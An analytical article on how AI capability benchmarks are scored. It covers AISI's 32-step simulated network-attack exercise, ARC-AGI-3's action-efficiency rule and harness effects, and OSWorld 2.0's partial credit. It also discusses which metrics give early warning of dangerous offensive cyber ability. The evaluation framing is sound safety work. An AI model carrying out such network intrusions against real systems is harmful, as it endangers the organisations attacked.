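The first completion of the exercise looked like a breakthrough, yet Marcus called Mythos Preview's place on the Epoch Capabilities Index "not actually far off trend". Both descriptions can be right if every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, as in the earlier calculation of task length. If the probability of success at each step is q, the average number of steps completed is q + q² + … + q^32, and the last term is the chance of finishing all 32.

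| Chance of failing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% |

The third and fourth rows have nearly the same averages as Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, respectively. In this model, the failure rate halves between the two rows, so task length doubles. Using the conversion between METR's time horizon and the index, that doubling corresponds to about four months of recent progress. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a gain of this size would put Mythos Preview only a little ahead of trend.

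The two readings also cover different abilities, and a model can be ahead of trend in cybersecurity but close to trend on an index that covers many fields. In February, AISI used a separate set of shorter cybersecurity tasks to estimate that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend, but AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and could not tell whether the two models marked a lasting change of pace.

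The index is a better guide than the exercise to whether AI in general is speeding up, because one unusual ability has limited influence on the index. The first completion of the exercise is weak evidence of a general acceleration, but the exercise is the better test of whether a particular kind of attack has become feasible. A model can stay on trend and still cross a dangerous threshold, so an on-trend index score is little reassurance about the attack.

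Even completing the exercise is only a proxy for real harm. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the exercise did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts wasted moves

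ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives credit for each level an agent finishes but reduces it when the agent uses many actions. It consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and measures that efficiency by counting actions. The count includes only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

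*VISTA* (2026) sets out the current rule. If an agent finishes a level in a actions, and the median person who finished it on a first try needed h, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the second level counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much. This score cannot exceed the share of levels finished, weighted the same way. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

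Squaring the ratio penalizes inefficiency more heavily. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level, whereas a simple ratio would give 50%. The table applies the rule to a game with six levels.

| | Levels finished | Actions compared with the median person | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 6 | Twice as many | 25% |
| Agent B | First 3 of 6 | The same | 29% |
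| Agent C | 6 of 6 | The same | 100% |

Agent B scores higher than agent A although it finishes half as many levels. Agent A could quadruple its score by halving its actions, without finishing any new levels. A sharp rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores can therefore come from new abilities, better use of old ones, or both.

momom2, a critic of the benchmark, argues that in practice it comes close to a binary test of whether an AI matches the best human. The formula itself is not that strict, since agent A still gets a quarter of the credit. But ARC Prize later observed a similar pattern in the strongest models, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Once such a model works out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even on games that both could finish. If the new pattern holds,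 the score will mostly follow the number of levels finished, at least for leading models.

### A new metric or new test conditions?

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. The scoring rule then compared the agent with the second-best human on each level and capped the level score at 100%. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median human and raised the cap to 115%.

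ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the old target impossible to reach, however well the player did afterwards. A player who easily beat the human target on every level but one would also still score below 100%.

In the revised March scores, Opus 4.6 overtook Gemini as the best model. Its score rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, while Gemini's rose only from 0.37% to 0.40%. The new rule may not explain the whole difference, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of several games on the same day. Both models still failed almost everything. An agent that finished only the first of six levels in every game, using five times the median number of actions, would score 0.19%.

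In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day under the same scoring rule. The scores differed because the runs used different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

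| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort in both harnesses and 45 points at high effort.

Testers can tell a change of metric from a change of test conditions by checking whether they can calculate the new score from a saved record of the agent's actions. They can do this when only the scoring rule changes. If the harness changes, the model acts differently, so they have to run the test again. The new score may reflect a real difference in what the whole system can do, even though the model is the same.

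News coverage often overlooked the difference in harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

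OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness affected the older model's scores. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages as the history grew. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages.

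OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings its customers use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness, which suits comparisons between companies' models, and the Provider Adapter, which is closer to what a customer would get. A trend line needs to use results from only one of the two.

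The token budget matters in the same way. In AISI's 32-step exercise, agents could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still completing more steps at that limit. According to The Decoder, older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early, while the newest models' curves climbed steeply beyond a million tokens. A small budget would therefore have hidden much of the newer models' lead.

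### OSWorld 2.0, scored both ways

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim with evidence from several programs. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task. Claude Opus 4.8's published result of 20.6% is the share of tasks it finished, while GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is partial credit, so the 52-point gap between them does not show an advance of that size. OpenAI also reported Astra's result for the offline tasks only. *RSIAgent* (2026) puts that subset at 82 of the 108 tasks in the August release, so the two results probably cover different sets of tasks as well.

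*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores every model by both partial credit and full completion. The last two rows of the table come from Snorkel AI's later leaderboard, also titled *OSWorld 2.0*.

| Model | Tasks finished | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
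| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Astra is 52 points on full completion but about 18 on partial credit, where Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the number of finished tasks more than doubled, while partial credit rose by about two fifths. (The leaderboard also has a lower result for Opus 5 at the same effort level, with 31.4% full completion and 68.3% partial credit.) Models can also rank differently on the two metrics. Opus 4.7 finished more tasks than GPT-5.5 but had slightly less partial credit.

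The paper concludes that extra computation mostly increases partial credit rather than full completion, but its comparison of GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 suggests the opposite. Opus 4.8 wrote six times as many tokens per task and scored only 5 points higher on partial credit, but it completed over 50% more tasks. These are different models, so the extra tokens may not have caused either gain.

OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and one that misses a final check. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and scoring is based on the state of the computer at the end, so an agent can reach the checkpoints in any order. But a score of 55% does not mean that the user has 55% of what she wanted, since an expenses claim with every receipt attached but the wrong total may be worse than no claim.

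*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) warns that a high partial score can hide one fatal violation among many satisfied items, and reports a separate measure of attempts with no violations. *Bank-World* instead sets the score to zero after certain mandatory failures.

Partial credit can also depend more on the judge than full completion does. In *Bank-World*'s longer conversations, Claude Opus had the most full passes under both AI judges. Opus also had the highest average partial credit under one judge, but Gemini led by 0.005 under the other.

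Full completion also depends on such choices. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) counts a task as finished when its partial score reaches a threshold, so a different threshold would change the completion rate even if the agents did the same work.

### Which metric gives earlier warning?

Completion is the right metric for judging whether an agent can already do harm, because an attack that stops halfway usually does not achieve its goal. But early warning requires a metric that moves while completions are still at zero. In the table of equal steps, cutting the failure rate per step from 20% to 10% more than doubles the average number of steps completed, from 4 to 9. The chance of finishing rises only from 0.1% to 3%, so ten attempts would probably include no completions at either rate.

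Measuring only full completion also hides partial progress in real tests. None of the models in the paper's analysis completed any OSWorld 2.0 task that takes people more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gives partial credit in security tests because agents often make measurable progress without solving the whole challenge.

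The main objection to partial credit is that steps differ in difficulty, and one hard step may block all the later ones. In a hypothetical four-stage test, a baseline model passes the stages with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 5% and 70%, each given that it has passed the earlier stages. Compared with this baseline, model X masters the first two stages, while model Y improves only at the third.

| | Chance of passing each stage | Average stages completed | Chance of finishing |
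|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90%, 80%, 5%, 70% | 1.7 | 2.5% |
| Model X | 100%, 100%, 5%, 70% | 2.1 | 3.5% |
| Model Y | 90%, 80%, 50%, 70% | 2.2 | 25% |

Models X and Y complete almost the same number of stages on average, but Y is seven times as likely to finish them all. An alarm set at an average of two stages would treat them alike. The average could also stay flat for years while models are stuck at the third stage, then start rising just before the first completion.

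The published averages from AISI's exercise do not rule out such an obstacle. Suppose Opus 4.6 always reached step 16 and stopped there, and Mythos Preview got past that point in 30% of attempts and then always finished. Mythos Preview would then average about 21 steps, close to the observed 22. The model with 32 equal steps fits the averages about as well. Under that model, the earlier rise in average steps would have given some warning of full completion, but with a single obstacle it might have given none.

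The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's second exercise, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the industrial part, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The shape of a progress curve also depends on the unit used to measure progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of the first exercise into nine milestones and scores progress by milestones. If one milestone contains eight steps and another only two, counting steps instead would produce a differently shaped curve from the same attempts. With either unit, gains of the same size can differ in difficulty.

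Testers can look past an obstacle by starting the agent beyond it. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes dividing a long task into stages, each with a clear condition for success, and running the same agent from a prepared checkpoint at the start of each stage. The result is its chance of passing stage i when the earlier stages are already complete:

q_i = Pr(stage i succeeds | all earlier stages succeeded)

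This resembles van Adrichem and colleagues' suggestion to test agents by replaying part of a successful attempt. In the invented exercise, the method would show that the third stage is the obstacle and that the baseline model already passes the fourth 70% of the time. Testers would then watch the third stage most closely, because the chance of finishing would rise in proportion to any improvement there.

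Multiplying the stage probabilities gives an estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the task. The actual chance may be lower, because in a full attempt the agent has to continue from its own earlier work, which may contain mistakes that a prepared checkpoint does not. It may also be higher, because the stages describe one route and a real task may have others. An agent that finds a way around the third stage could finish without any improvement on the measure that testers were watching.
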